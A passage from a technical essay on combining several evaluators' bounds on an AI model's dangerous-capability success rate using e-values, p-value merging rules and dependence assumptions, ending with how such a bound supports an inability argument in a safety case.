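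Rejecting a hypothesis when its e-value, E, is at least 1/α gives a test with error level α. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. Markov's inequality, which also gave the guarantee for voting, implies that E reaches 1/α with probability at most α times its expected value. If the hypothesis is true, that expected value is at most 1, so the test wrongly rejects it with probability at most α.

### Why averages survive dependence and products do not

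Suppose three evaluators each have an e-value for the same hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, each e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so their average has an expected value of at most (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1. As in the proof of the union bound, this holds however the evaluators' errors are related. The average is therefore also an e-value, and the aggregator can reject the hypothesis when the average reaches 20. In betting terms, the sceptic splits one dollar equally between three contracts.

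Multiplying the e-values gives agreement more weight than averaging does. It is like betting the winnings from each bet on the next, and it is valid if the evaluators are independent, but it can fail badly if they aren't. If all three report the same 300 attempts and the true rate is 0.5%, there is a 22% chance that the model fails every attempt. Each evaluator's e-value against "the rate is at least 0.5%" is then 4.5. The average is also 4.5, but the product is 91, so the aggregator would wrongly reject the hypothesis 22% of the time. The product has an expected value of about 20, when it should be at most 1.

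A product of e-values is also valid without independence if the evaluations happen in sequence and each bet is fair given the earlier results.

### Why no other merging rule does better

Other rules, such as the geometric mean, are also valid under arbitrary dependence, but they have no advantage over averaging. Vovk and Wang (2020) proved this in *E-values* for symmetric rules, which treat the evaluators alike. Whenever a symmetric rule gives a merged e-value above 1, the average is at least as large.

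The proof constructs a case in which a rule that returns more than the average would not produce a valid e-value. Suppose that a symmetric rule merges the e-values 40, 15 and 5 into 25, although their average is 20. Suppose also that, when the hypothesis is true, the three evaluators receive 40, 15 and 5 in random order with probability 1/20, and otherwise all receive 0. Each evaluator's expected value is then 20 × 1/20 = 1, so all three have valid e-values. But a symmetric rule ignores the order, so it returns 25 whenever the evaluators receive 40, 15 and 5. Its expected value is therefore at least 25 × 1/20 = 1.25, which is above the limit of 1 for an e-value.

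The random shuffle works only if the rule is symmetric. Wang (2025), in *The only admissible way of merging arbitrary e-values*, removed this restriction. Wang proved that the admissible rules, those that no other valid rule improves on, are exactly the weighted averages

w₀ + w₁E₁ + … + w_KE_K,

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The weight w₀ is money that the sceptic keeps instead of betting. An aggregator who wants a 95% bound should set it to zero, since it only makes a threshold of 20 harder to reach.

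Wang's proof uses optimal transport duality, a technique for finding the worst possible dependence between quantities whose individual distributions are known. Later that year, Clerico (2025) published *A simple geometric proof for the characterisation of e-merging functions*. The rule's output can be pictured as the height of a surface above the space of possible inputs. Any mixture of inputs that averages to 1 for each evaluator could arise from valid e-values, so the rule's outputs must also average at most 1 over that mixture. The lowest concave (dome-shaped) surface covering the rule therefore has a height of at most 1 above the point where all inputs equal 1. A plane through height 1 at that point can then lie above the whole dome, and its equation is a weighted average. Clerico's proof also covers rules whose output sometimes falls when an input rises, which Wang's definition excludes.

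These theorems settle how to merge arbitrary e-values, but not which e-value each evaluator should calculate. That choice greatly affects the merged bound.

### An e-value from counts

Suppose an evaluator sees x successes in n independent attempts and wants an e-value for the hypothesis that the rate is at least p₀. They choose a lower rate, q, and divide the probability of the data at rate q by the probability at rate p₀:

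E(p₀) = (q/p₀)^x × ((1 − q)/(1 − p₀))^(n − x).

This is a likelihood ratio. In betting terms, each failure multiplies the sceptic's money by (1 − q)/(1 − p₀), a little more than 1, and each success multiplies it by q/p₀, less than 1. With p₀ = 1% and q = 1/300, a failure increases the money by about 0.7% and a success removes two-thirds of it.

To check that this is an e-value, suppose the true rate is r. The expected multiplier for one attempt is

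r × q/p₀ + (1 − r) × (1 − q)/(1 − p₀).

When r = p₀, this is q + (1 − q) = 1. When r is higher, it is less than 1 because successes, which lose money, are more likely. Since the attempts are independent, the expected value of the whole product is at most 1 whenever r ≥ p₀. This step requires independence between attempts within one evaluator's test, but the evaluators can still depend on each other in any way.

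The evaluator must fix q before seeing the data. Choosing the q that best fits the data would always increase the score, and its expected value could then exceed 1. Results by Ramdas and Wang imply that someone with a single report could choose q this way and still reject when the score reaches 20, with an error rate of at most 5%. But the score would no longer be an e-value, so an aggregator couldn't safely average it with others.

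### From e-values to a merged bound

For each candidate rate p₀, the aggregator averages the evaluators' e-values and excludes p₀ if the average reaches 1/α. The merged upper bound is the rate at which exclusion begins. *Confidence and discoveries with e-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2021) calls the set of remaining rates an e-confidence region. This region misses the true rate only if the average e-value at that rate reaches 1/α, which happens with probability at most α. Testing many candidate rates needs no further correction, because only one of them is the true rate.

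The simplest choice is q = 0, a bet that the model will never succeed. The formula then gives (1 − p₀)^(−n) after no successes and 0 after one or more. If three evaluators each report no successes in 300 attempts, their e-values are equal, and the average reaches 20 when (1 − p₀)^300 = 0.05. The merged bound is therefore 0.99%, the lowest that the duplicate-data argument allows.

If one evaluator sees a success, its e-value is 0 and the other two must each reach 30 to bring the average to 20. This raises the merged bound to 1.13%. If two evaluators see a success, the remaining e-value must reach 60, and the merged bound is 1.36%, the same as the union bound gives. If all three see a success, every e-value is 0 and there is no merged bound.

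An evaluator who expects a few successes can bet on a higher rate, such as q = 1/300. They can also put half of the dollar on each value of q, since the average of two e-values is an e-value. The table shows the merged 95% bound for three evaluators who make 300 attempts each:

| Successes in the three reports | Average, q = 0 | Average, q = 1/300 | Average, half on each | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
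| 0, 0, 0 | 0.99% | 1.32% | 1.12% | 1.36% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.13% | 1.42% | 1.24% | 1.36% |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1.36% | 1.57% | 1.44% | 1.36% |
| 1, 1, 1 | none | 1.90% | 2.17% | 2.00% |

The bet on q = 0 does worse than the union bound only when every evaluator sees a success. Splitting the dollar avoids that failure and still beats the union bound when at most one evaluator sees a success.

When each of the three evaluators sees exactly one success, q = 1/300 is the best choice, but the resulting bound is only slightly lower than the union bound. A single report of one success has an exact bound of 1.57%, and publishing the highest of the three ordinary 95% bounds would give the same figure. With two evaluators, the union bound is slightly lower, at 1.84% compared with 1.90% for averaging. With ten, the union bound rises to 2.45% while the averaged bound stays at 1.90%, because averaging adds no penalty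 for more evaluators when their results agree.

### When the evaluators' results differ

In the opening example, the three evaluators had upper bounds of 0.6%, 1% and 1.5%. If none saw a success, they made about 498, 298 and 198 attempts. Averaging their e-values with q = 0 gives a merged bound of 0.76%, compared with 0.82% for the union bound and 0.94% for Hommel's method. Weighting the evaluators by their planned number of attempts would give a bound of 0.70%.

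The figure of 0.76% is below 0.82%, the lower limit here for any symmetric rule that merges p-values under arbitrary dependence. This is possible because such a rule has to work for p-values with any distribution, while the e-values rely on the data being counts of independent attempts and provide no evidence if a success occurs.

Averaging does less well on the three conflicting counts of GPT-5.5's successes at AISI's 32-step network attack, which were 1, 2 and 3 in ten attempts. Under the same assumptions, the average e-value with q = 10% gives an upper bound of 51.9%. The union bound gives 47.2%, and the middle of three 96.7% bounds is 53.7%. Only the lowest count provides much evidence against a rate near 50%, so the aggregator gains little from the other two.

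### The union bound and voting are also averages

The union bound is one way of averaging e-values. Suppose each of three evaluators reports an e-value of 60 if their 98.3% bound excludes a given rate, and 0 otherwise. If that rate is the true one, the bound excludes it with probability at most 1/60, so the expected e-value is at most 1. The average reaches 20 if at least one evaluator reports 60, which is the union bound's rule. If the evaluators instead use 96.7% bounds and report 30 or 0, the average reaches 20 only if at least two of them exclude the rate, so the merged bound is the middle of the three.

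Ramdas and Wang describe a general result that every admissible method of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence converts them to e-values and averages those. The methods therefore differ in the bets that the evaluators place.

This also explains why the union bound can give a tighter bound than averaging. With q = 1/300 and a candidate rate of 1.9%, one success gives an e-value of 20, while no successes would have given 116. With two evaluators, an e-value of 40 from either one is enough. An e-value's expectation can be at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested, so the excess above 40 leaves less for other outcomes. The union bound corresponds to an e-value that is either 40 or 0, so it can reach 40 more often.

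Koning (2026), in *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing*, makes a related criticism of the e-value literature, which usually chooses the bet that maximises the expected logarithm of the payout. This choice suits evidence that accumulates over a long series of experiments. If a decision needs an e-value of 1/α after one batch of data, Koning recommends choosing the bet without giving any credit for the part of a payout above 1/α. An aggregator publishing one 95% bound is in nearly this position, except that a payout above 20 can offset a low one from another evaluator.

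### Different rates and faulty evaluators

Averaging assumes that the evaluators all bound the same rate. If their setups have different success rates, each e-value still has an expected value of at most 1 when *every* rate is at least p₀. The merged bound is therefore a valid bound on the lowest rate, which is rarely what a safety case needs.

This problem is easy to miss when q = 0. If two evaluators each see no successes in 300 attempts and a third sees 30, the merged bound is 1.13%, the same as if the third had seen only one success. To bound the largest rate, the aggregator has to use the *smallest* e-value at each candidate rate, because any one of the evaluators could have the dangerous setup.

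A faulty evaluator is also more dangerous under averaging than under voting. If a broken tool stops the model from ever succeeding and the evaluator makes thousands of attempts, the resulting e-value is enormous. It can raise the average above 20 for almost any success rate being tested, whatever the other two evaluators found.

The aggregator can prevent this by capping each e-value. An e-value stays valid when lowered, so with three evaluators the aggregator can replace any value above 30 with 30. One evaluator can then contribute at most 10 to the average, and a rate can't be excluded without support from at least one other evaluator. If one of the three always reports the maximum, a true rate is excluded only when the other two e-values add up to at least 30. Their expected sum is at most 2, so by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most 2/30. Coverage is then at least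 93.3%, even if one evaluator is always wrong.

The cap does not raise the merged bound when three evaluators each see no successes in 300 attempts, or when only one of them sees a success. In the opening example, it raises the bound from 0.76% to 1.03%.

### What evaluators would have to publish

An aggregator needs each evaluator's e-value at every candidate rate. The evaluators could publish these as a curve or as a table with closely spaced rates. If the attempts are independent, they could instead publish the number of attempts and successes, and the aggregator could compute the e-values from those counts.

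If q is known and above zero, a curve is no more private than the counts, because two points on it give two equations that anyone can solve for the numbers of successes and failures. If q = 0, a curve that is zero everywhere reveals only that there was at least one success.

A curve lets the evaluator account for features of the test that counts leave out. In the earlier example of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, the attempts at one task may be closely related, but suppose the tasks are independent draws from a larger population. For a hypothesis about the mean of any non-negative quantity, Ramdas and Wang give an e-value equal to the observed value divided by the largest mean the hypothesis allows. Here the quantity is the share of failed attempts at a task. If the success rate is at least p₀, this share has a mean of at most 1 − p₀, so dividing it by 1 − p₀ gives an e-value for each task.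 The evaluator can multiply these e-values because the tasks are independent.

If all 300 attempts fail, the result is (1 − p₀)^(−30), and the 95% bound is 9.5%, the same as for 30 independent failed attempts. If one attempt succeeds, the e-value for that task falls by a tenth and the bound rises to 9.8%. The calculation requires no assumption about how the ten attempts at a task are related.

A single published interval is much less useful. From a 95% upper bound alone, the aggregator can construct only the e-value used in the proof for voting, which is 20 for rates above the bound and 0 for rates below it. The average of three such e-values reaches 20 only where all three evaluators exclude the rate, so the merged 95% bound is again the highest of the three. Lowering the threshold to 13.3, the average when two of the three exclude the rate, gives the majority vote.

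### Converting p-values afterwards

Evaluators who have p-values but no e-values can convert the p-values to e-values. A function that does this for any valid p-value is called a calibrator. It must never give a smaller e-value for a smaller p-value, and the area under its curve between 0 and 1 must be at most 1. The second condition keeps the expected e-value at or below 1 when the p-value is uniformly distributed over that range, as it can be if the hypothesis is true.

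The standard family of calibrators is κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance. The table shows the e-values for three p-values, including the most that the family could give if the user knew the best κ:

| Calibrator | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard family, best κ in hindsight | 2.5 | 8.0 | 53 |
| p^(−1/2) − 1 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 31 |
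| 20 if p ≤ 0.05, otherwise 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The first row shows upper limits rather than valid e-values, because no single κ is best for every p-value. Vovk and Wang warn that these limits, which researchers sometimes report, are overoptimistic. Even with them, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of at most 2.5, far below the 20 needed to reject at the 5% level. The last row reaches 20 because it keeps only whether the p-value is at most 0.05, so averaging those e-values amounts to voting.

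The loss comes from converting p-values to e-values. With no successes in 300 attempts, the p-value at a rate of 0.99% is 0.05, and the bet on q = 0 gives an e-value of 20 at the same rate. Conversion with the standard family requires a p-value of about 0.003 to reach an e-value of 20, even with the best κ for that threshold. Three matching reports would then have a merged bound of 1.90% instead of 0.99%. Evaluators should therefore calculate e-values directly from their data.

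An aggregator can convert confidence bounds in the same way, but only if the evaluators publish them at several confidence levels. Ramdas and Wang show that a converted 95% interval is the original method's interval at a higher confidence level, which is 99.8% for the calibrator p^(−1/2) − 1.

### Choosing the error level after seeing the results

With ordinary tests, the aggregator must fix the error level in advance. Ramdas and Wang point out that even a p-value of 0.0001 does not justify a claim at the 5% level if the researcher chose that level after seeing the data. E-values allow the level to be chosen after seeing the data, though with a different kind of guarantee. Koning credits Grünwald (2024) and others with extending testing theory to error levels that depend on the data.

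Suppose a regulator asks whether a model's success rate is below 1.5%. If three evaluators each report no successes in 300 attempts, their average e-value against rates of 1.5% or more is 93, using q = 0. The aggregator can then state that the rate is below 1.5% at an error level of 1/93, or about 1.1%. If one evaluator had seen a success, the average would be 62 and the error level 1.6%. If two had, the average would be 31 and the error level 3.2%.

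The guarantee weights each false claim by 1 divided by its stated error level. A false claim at the 1% level has a weight of 100, and one at the 5% level has a weight of 20. The expected weight is at most 1, however the aggregator chooses the level. This is because the aggregator makes a claim at level α only if the e-value is at least 1/α, so the weight of a false claim is never larger than the e-value, whose expected value is at most 1.

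If the level is always 5%, this reduces to the usual guarantee, because an expected loss of 1, with a loss of 20 per false claim, allows errors 5% of the time. If the level varies, the guarantee holds only on average across levels, so fewer than 95% of the bounds labelled "95%" may be correct.

For example, suppose a single evaluator makes 300 attempts at a model with a true success rate of 1%. The aggregator publishes a 95% bound if there are no successes and a 90% bound otherwise. The 95% label appears in 4.9% of repetitions, always on a bound of 0.99%, so every bound with that label is below the true rate and therefore wrong. The guarantee still holds because these errors have an expected loss of 0.98, which leaves room for almost no errors in the 90% bounds.

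The freedom to choose the confidence level also lets a developer report a lower number by accepting less confidence. Three reports of no successes in 300 attempts support a bound of 0.99% at 95% confidence, but also one of 0.8% at 91%. Both are legitimate if the developer states the level, but a regulator who wants to compare models would need to set one level for everybody. The value of q, the weights and the list of evaluators must be fixed before the results come in. The same e-values must also be used at every level, which rules out the union bound's 60-or-0 bets because they are designed for a 5% error.

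Researchers disagree about how to describe e-values below 20. Ramdas and Wang suggest the statistician Harold Jeffreys's rule of thumb that an e-value above 3.16 is "substantial" evidence, roughly comparable to a p-value below 0.05. Koning objects that an e-value of 3.16 justifies rejection only at level 1/3.16, or about 32%. Koning's reading is safer for an upper bound in a safety case, because Markov's inequality guarantees no lower level unless the aggregator knows more about the e-value's distribution.

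## How much power is lost, and which assumptions recover it

A valid merged bound is of little use if even a safe model rarely gets a bound low enough to pass. Power is the probability that a procedure certifies a rate as below a threshold when the rate is below it. To see how much power is lost by allowing for arbitrary dependence, suppose that three evaluators bound a common rate and that a developer must show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1%.

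### Certifying a rate below 1%

Each of the three evaluators uses the simplest e-value from the previous section, the bet that the model never succeeds. The model passes if the average of the three e-values is at least 20.

An evaluator with no successes needs an e-value of 20 if the other two also have none, 30 if one of them has a success, and 60 if both do. Rejecting a success rate of 1% then takes 299, 339 or 408 attempts per evaluator, respectively. The union bound also requires 408.

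Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, so the model should pass. The table gives the power at each sample size. In the last column, all the attempts are known to be independent, and the aggregator uses the total number of successes.

| Attempts per evaluator | Evaluators who must see no successes | Power, independent evaluators | Power, duplicate runs | Power, pooled count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | all three | 41% | 74% | 98.7% |
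| 339 | any two | 80% | 71% | 99.6% |
| 408 | any one | 96% | 66% | 99.97% |

With 299 attempts each, three independent evaluators each have a 74% chance of seeing no successes, and the chance that all three see none is 0.741³, or 41%. With 408 attempts each, the chance that a given evaluator sees none falls to 66%, and the chance that all three see at least one success is 0.335³, or 4%.

The ranking reverses for duplicate runs because the three evaluators then always agree, so tolerating a dissenting evaluator doesn't help and the extra attempts only add chances for a success. The reversal therefore comes from the sample sizes. If every evaluator made 408 attempts and the evaluators were independent, power would be 29% if all three had to see no successes, 74% if at least two did, and 96% if at least one did. With duplicate runs, power would be 66% in all three cases.

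Power also jumps at these sample sizes. It is 36% with 338 attempts per independent evaluator and 80% with 339. It then falls slowly to 74% at 407 attempts before jumping to 96%. A developer who plans such a test should choose one of the three numbers in the table and avoid the values just below them.

Pooling does much better because it allows a few successes. The limit is three in 897 attempts, four in 1,017 or six in 1,224. Pooling also works with far fewer attempts. The minimum is 299 in total, or about 100 per evaluator, which gives 74% power. With 628 attempts, the model can succeed twice and still pass, and the power is 97%. The union bound needs nearly twice as many attempts to reach 96%.

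The gap is wider for a model closer to the threshold. If the true rate is 0.5% and each evaluator makes 408 attempts, the power is 59% with pooling, 34% with the union bound and independent evaluators, and 13% with the union bound and duplicate runs.

A single evaluator who made all 1,224 attempts could also use the pooled count if the attempts were independent of each other. A developer who cared only about power should therefore hire one evaluator instead of three whose independence nobody can establish. Hiring three has to be justified by the protection it gives against a faulty evaluator.

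### The published price of arbitrary dependence

Statisticians have measured this loss for many ways of merging p-values. A method rejects a hypothesis when its combined figure falls below a threshold, and the threshold has to be lower if the method must work under arbitrary dependence. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, define the "price for validity" as the ratio of two thresholds, the one that a known form of dependence would allow and the one that arbitrary dependence requires. For 50 p-values and an error level of 1%, they report these prices:

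| Method | Price if the p-values are independent | Price if they are identical |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound | 1.005 | 50 |
| Simes | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Cauchy | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Harmonic mean | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Geometric mean (Fisher) | 70 | 2.7 |

Knowing that the evaluators are independent barely helps an aggregator who uses only the smallest p-value, which is why the union bound loses so little power in that case. For three evaluators and an error level of 5%, the union bound compares the smallest p-value with 1.67%. Under known independence, the threshold could rise only to 1.70%, and the required number of attempts would fall from 408 to 406. To benefit more, the aggregator has to switch to a method that adds up evidence from several evaluators, and the table shows that those methods lose a lot of power when they have to allow for unknown dependence.

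Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on 3,170 p-values from a study of gene activity in two types of hereditary breast tumour. They repeatedly removed the smallest p-value until the combined result was no longer significant at the 5% level. With thresholds for arbitrary dependence, every method lost significance after one or two removals. With thresholds for independence, the result stayed significant for about 20 removals with Simes's method, 70 with the Cauchy method, 110 with the harmonic mean and 400 with Fisher's method. The figure of 400 isn't a good reason to use Fisher's method, because nobody can check from one set of p-values whether they are independent.

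The Cauchy and harmonic-mean methods are heavy-tailed combination tests, which became popular in genetics because they seemed to tolerate unknown dependence without the union bound's loss of power. They convert each p-value into a score that grows very quickly as the p-value approaches zero, and then average the scores. In the harmonic-mean test, the score is 1/p.

Gui, Jiang and Wang (2023), in *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests*, found that these tests lose much of their advantage over the union bound in the cases where earlier work had proved them valid. Those proofs assume asymptotic independence, meaning that when one p-value is extremely small, the chance that another is equally small approaches zero. Normally distributed test statistics have this property unless they are perfectly correlated. Under asymptotic independence, one score dominates the average,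 and the test becomes equivalent to the union bound as the error level approaches zero.

In *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence*, Gui, Mao and colleagues (2025) later proved when these tests can have strictly more power than the union bound, for a broad class of dependence and very small error levels. At least two p-values must have the strongest signals, and those p-values must not be asymptotically independent. In one simulation with 100 moderately dependent p-values, all carrying a signal, the heavy-tailed tests had power close to 1 at signal strengths where the union bound's power was still near zero.

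With three evaluators, the harmonic-mean test gains much less over averaging e-values. If an evaluator sees no successes, 1/p equals the e-value for the bet that the model never succeeds. The harmonic-mean test therefore differs from averaging those e-values only in giving some credit to evaluators who saw a success. If one of the three evaluators sees a single success, the harmonic-mean test at its nominal 5% threshold needs 328 attempts per evaluator, while averaging needs 339. If two evaluators each see one, the figures are 373 and 408. But an aggregator who uses this test gives up the guarantee under arbitrary dependence. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the error level of a harmonic-mean test on three p-values can reach about 14% in the worst case.

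### If the evaluators' errors tend to agree

Simes's method loses the least power of the methods that do about equally well under independence and duplication. It is Hommel's method without the correction that divides each error level by 1.83. With three evaluators, the aggregator compares their lowest 98.3% bound, middle 96.7% bound and highest 95% bound, and publishes whichever is lowest.

This is valid if the evaluators' errors are positively dependent in a suitable way, so that a misleading result from one makes misleading results from the others no less likely. Chen and colleagues cite proofs for several such cases, including normally distributed test statistics with no negative correlations. In their simulations of such statistics, the error level was right at every strength of correlation they tried, from independence to duplication.

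Most links between evaluators, such as shared tasks, graders and software, should push their errors in the same direction. To justify the assumption, the evaluators would need a protocol that rules out the exceptions, mainly cases where giving one evaluator the hard tasks leaves the easy ones for another. The proofs require a stricter condition than positive correlation, so the aggregator would still be relying partly on judgement. If the assumption is false, the error level can rise from 5% to 9.2%, which is fairly mild compared with what can happen when independence is wrongly assumed.

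The benefit of Simes's method is also modest. When three evaluators each see no successes in 300 attempts, the merged bound stays at 0.99%, because positive dependence includes the case where all three reports are duplicates. If each evaluator instead sees one success, Simes's method gives 1.57%, while the union bound gives 2.00% and the bet on no successes gives no bound. In the opening example, Simes's method lowers the bound from Hommel's 0.94% to 0.82%, but averaging e-values gave 0.76% without any assumption about dependence. Simes's method is therefore most useful to an aggregator who has bounds at several confidence levels but no counts.

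### Fresh tasks and runs

The largest gain comes from multiplying e-values. If three evaluators each make 100 attempts and see no successes, each has an e-value of 2.73 against a rate of 1%. The average is 2.73, far too low for the model to pass, but the product is 20.4, which is enough. In the running example, with 300 attempts per evaluator, multiplication lowers the merged bound from 0.99% to 0.33%, the same bound as for 900 attempts by one evaluator.

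The aggregator can multiply e-values without full independence if each one is valid given the results before it. Ramdas and Wang describe laboratories that report in turn and meet this condition. If the hypothesis is true, the next e-value has an expected value of at most 1 whatever the earlier evaluators found. Multiplying by it can't raise the expected value of the running product, so the product is also an e-value. A later evaluator may use the earlier results to decide how many attempts to make or which rate to bet on.

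In a suitable protocol, an independent body would hold one large private collection of tasks, draw from it at random and give each task to only one evaluator. Each evaluator would make its own attempts with the same model and setup. Drawing without repeats from a finite collection does not invalidate the bet on no successes. If the model either always solves or always fails a given task, each failure removes a task it can't solve, so the share of solvable tasks among those left can only rise.

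Multiplying bets on no successes has a serious weakness, because a single success anywhere makes the product zero. Vovk and Wang (2022), in *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*, describe a more cautious strategy in which the sceptic bets part of the money at each stage and keeps the rest. They prove that no valid rule for merging sequential e-values can beat every strategy of this type. Averaging and multiplying everything are both strategies of this type.

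If the sceptic bets half of the money on each evaluator's result, three reports of no successes in 300 attempts give a bound of 0.49%. One evaluator with a success raises it to 0.82%. Another option is to bet everything on a low but positive rate, such as 0.1%, so that a success reduces the money without eliminating it:

| Successes in the three reports | Average, bet on 0% | Product, bet on 0% | Product, bet on 0.1% | Exact bound from the pooled count |
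|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.99% | 0.33% | 0.43% | 0.33% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.13% | none | 0.64% | 0.53% |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1.36% | none | 0.92% | 0.70% |
| 1, 1, 1 | none | none | 1.28% | 0.86% |

The pooled count gives the lowest bound in every row, but the aggregator must fix the number of attempts in advance. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1% and a developer hires evaluators one at a time, each making 300 attempts. The developer checks the pooled count after each report and stops as soon as the model passes. The chance of wrongly certifying the model within three reports is then 6.7%. A product of e-values keeps its error level at 5% under this kind of stopping, so it is the better choice when the number of evaluators isn't known at the start.

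Independence is less useful to an aggregator who has no counts or e-values. Fisher's method, which multiplies p-values, needs 209 attempts from each of the three evaluators (627 in total), even if none of them sees a success. Gasparin and Ramdas give a voting rule for independent intervals that uses the binomial distribution to choose the number of votes required. By the same reasoning, a majority vote of three independent intervals has 95% coverage if each has a confidence level of only 86.5%. The model then passes if any two evaluators see no successes in 199 attempts each, which happens 91% of the time at a true rate of 0.1%. But evaluators would have to publish 86.5% intervals, and they normally don't.

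Multiplication fails badly if the runs are not fresh. If the three evaluators with 100 attempts each had all reported the same runs, a model with a true rate of 1% would pass 37% of the time. Even with partial overlap, where 50 of each evaluator's 100 tasks were common to all three, the error level would be 13% if the model got the same result every time it attempted a given task.

Independence between evaluators does not correct errors within each evaluation. Yang and Xue (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing*, give an example for the heavy-tailed tests in which the test statistics are independent, but the p-values are calculated from a normal distribution when the true distribution has much heavier tails. The combined test then has the wrong error level. They also point out that a small absolute error in a p-value can be large relative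 to the tiny probabilities that such tests rely on.

For capability tests, repeated attempts are the more likely source of this problem. Suppose each evaluator's 100 attempts are ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model always solves or always fails a given task. Even if the evaluators are independent, they have tested only 30 tasks between them. With a true success rate of 1%, the model would wrongly pass 74% of the time.

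### Exchangeable reports

A weaker assumption is that the reports are exchangeable, meaning that relabeling the evaluators would not change the reports' joint distribution. This would be reasonable if a central body gave every evaluator the same number of randomly chosen tasks and the same setup. The evaluators could still depend on each other, as long as every pair was equally dependent.

Exchangeability doesn't help with reports that match. Three copies of the same report are exchangeable, so the duplicate-data argument still applies and the bound for the running example stays at 0.99%. Exchangeability doesn't improve the union bound either, because that bound's worst case, in which at most one evaluator errs at a time, is exchangeable if each evaluator is equally likely to err. *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion* (2026) finds that, under exchangeability, rules based on averages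 are at least as efficient as under arbitrary dependence. As before, rules based on the minimum give tighter bounds than these Markov-based rules when there are two inputs, and neither kind is always better when there are more.

Gasparin and Ramdas show that if the intervals are exchangeable, the aggregator can take a majority vote after each report and keep the rates that win every vote, without shuffling the intervals first. With three evaluators this adds nothing, because the result is the intersection of the first two intervals, and the union bound already guarantees that intersection the same 90% coverage.

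Five is the smallest odd number of evaluators for which the exchangeability assumption matters. With five, the merged set includes a rate only if it is in both of the first two intervals and at least one of the next two. The fifth interval has no effect. If the reports are not exchangeable, the guarantee falls to 85%. In the worst case, the first evaluator errs alone 5% of the time, the second errs alone another 5%, and the third and fourth err together another 5%.

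For exchangeable e-values, *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) similarly gives tests that are more powerful than comparing the overall average with 1/α. One such test rejects the hypothesis if the running average reaches 1/α after any report. It gives only a yes-or-no decision, not a merged e-value.

In the certification problem, with 339 attempts per evaluator, the model passes if the first evaluator sees no successes or if both of the others see none. With independent evaluators and a true rate of 0.1%, this rule raises power from 80% to 86%. If the reports are not exchangeable, its error level can reach 6.6%.

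An aggregator can avoid this risk by shuffling the reports, because a random order makes any set of reports exchangeable. Assuming exchangeability therefore only removes the need to shuffle.

### Known overlap of tasks

If the aggregator knows how many tasks the evaluators share, it doesn't have to assume the worst kind of dependence. The calculation is particularly simple when no evaluator sees a success. Suppose the evaluators used D distinct tasks in total, drawn independently from the same population, and the overlap doesn't depend on the results. When several evaluators try the same task, the chance that they all fail is at most the chance that any given one of them fails, which averages 1 − r over the population, where r is the success rate. The probability of no successes is therefore at most (1 − r)^D, and the zero-success formula applies with D in place of n.

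Suppose three evaluators each make one attempt at 300 tasks, of which 150 are common to all three. Together they cover 600 distinct tasks, so the merged bound is 0.50%, between the 0.33% for fully independent evaluators and the 0.99% for arbitrary dependence. The aggregator doesn't need to know how strongly repeated attempts at one task are correlated, because this bound counts each task only once.

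Evaluators could count the overlap without exposing the questions by giving an independent body a coded fingerprint of each task. This would detect exact copies but might miss reworded tasks or several variants of one template. If only 400 of the 600 apparently distinct tasks really differed, the probability of wrongly reporting a bound of 0.50% could be almost 14%.

Once there are successes, the aggregator needs a correction for correlation. The same problem arises in meta-analysis when two medical studies include some of the same patients. If K evaluators have unbiased estimates with the same standard error s, and each pair has correlation ρ, the standard error of their average is

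s × √((1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K).

With three evaluators and a standard error of 4 points each, the average has a standard error of 2.3 points if the correlation ρ between their errors is 0, 3.3 if it is 0.5 and 4 if it is 1. An aggregator who knows ρ can use the right figure to build a normal interval. If ρ is 0.5 but the aggregator assumes independence, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value only 83% of the time. Assuming a correlation of 0.25 raises coverage to 91%. These calculations also require approximately normal errors, so they work poorly for rates near zero.

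Even knowing the true correlation may not be enough to control errors at a strict level. Gui and colleagues tested a version of Fisher's method that adjusts for correlation, using the exact correlations, which a real aggregator would have to estimate. In their simulations, it still rejected true hypotheses too often at an error level of 0.5%, because matching the mean and variance of a statistic does not determine the probability of its extreme values. At the 5% level, it had good power when every test carried a signal, but sometimes had less power than the union bound when only a few did.

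## What a merged bound can support in a safety case

An aggregator who has merged several reports can state that a model's success rate is below, say, 0.99%. A safety case needs a claim about harm, and the developer has to argue from one to the other. The simplest way is an argument from inability, which holds that the model is safe in some respect because it can't do the dangerous thing, even with no safeguards. With evaluators' results as the evidence, the argument has these steps:

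1. Each evaluator's interval is valid, so it contains the rate it measures at least as often as its stated confidence level requires.
2. The evaluators measured the relevant rate, meaning the one that a real attacker's tools and budget would produce.
3. The rate on the test tasks carries over to real use.
4. A rate below the threshold means that the risk is acceptable.
5. The merged bound is below the threshold, so the risk from this capability is acceptable.

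Merging controls only sampling error, which matters in steps 1 and 5. If each evaluator's interval is valid, the merged interval is also valid, however the evaluators' errors are related. The merging rule also determines which tested rate the bound covers. For example, publishing the highest upper bound covers the largest tested rate. But no rule can cover a setup that nobody tested or correct a bias that all the evaluators share, so merging cannot establish step 2.

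### Where the bound enters the argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out an inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start from the claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and split it into smaller claims until test results can support them, which happens only near the bottom of the structure. One of these smaller claims concerns a technical non-expert who uses the model to attack critical national infrastructure with the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer tests for this with proxy tasks, hacking challenges that stand in for the real attack, and sets the pass mark by how well human apprentices do.

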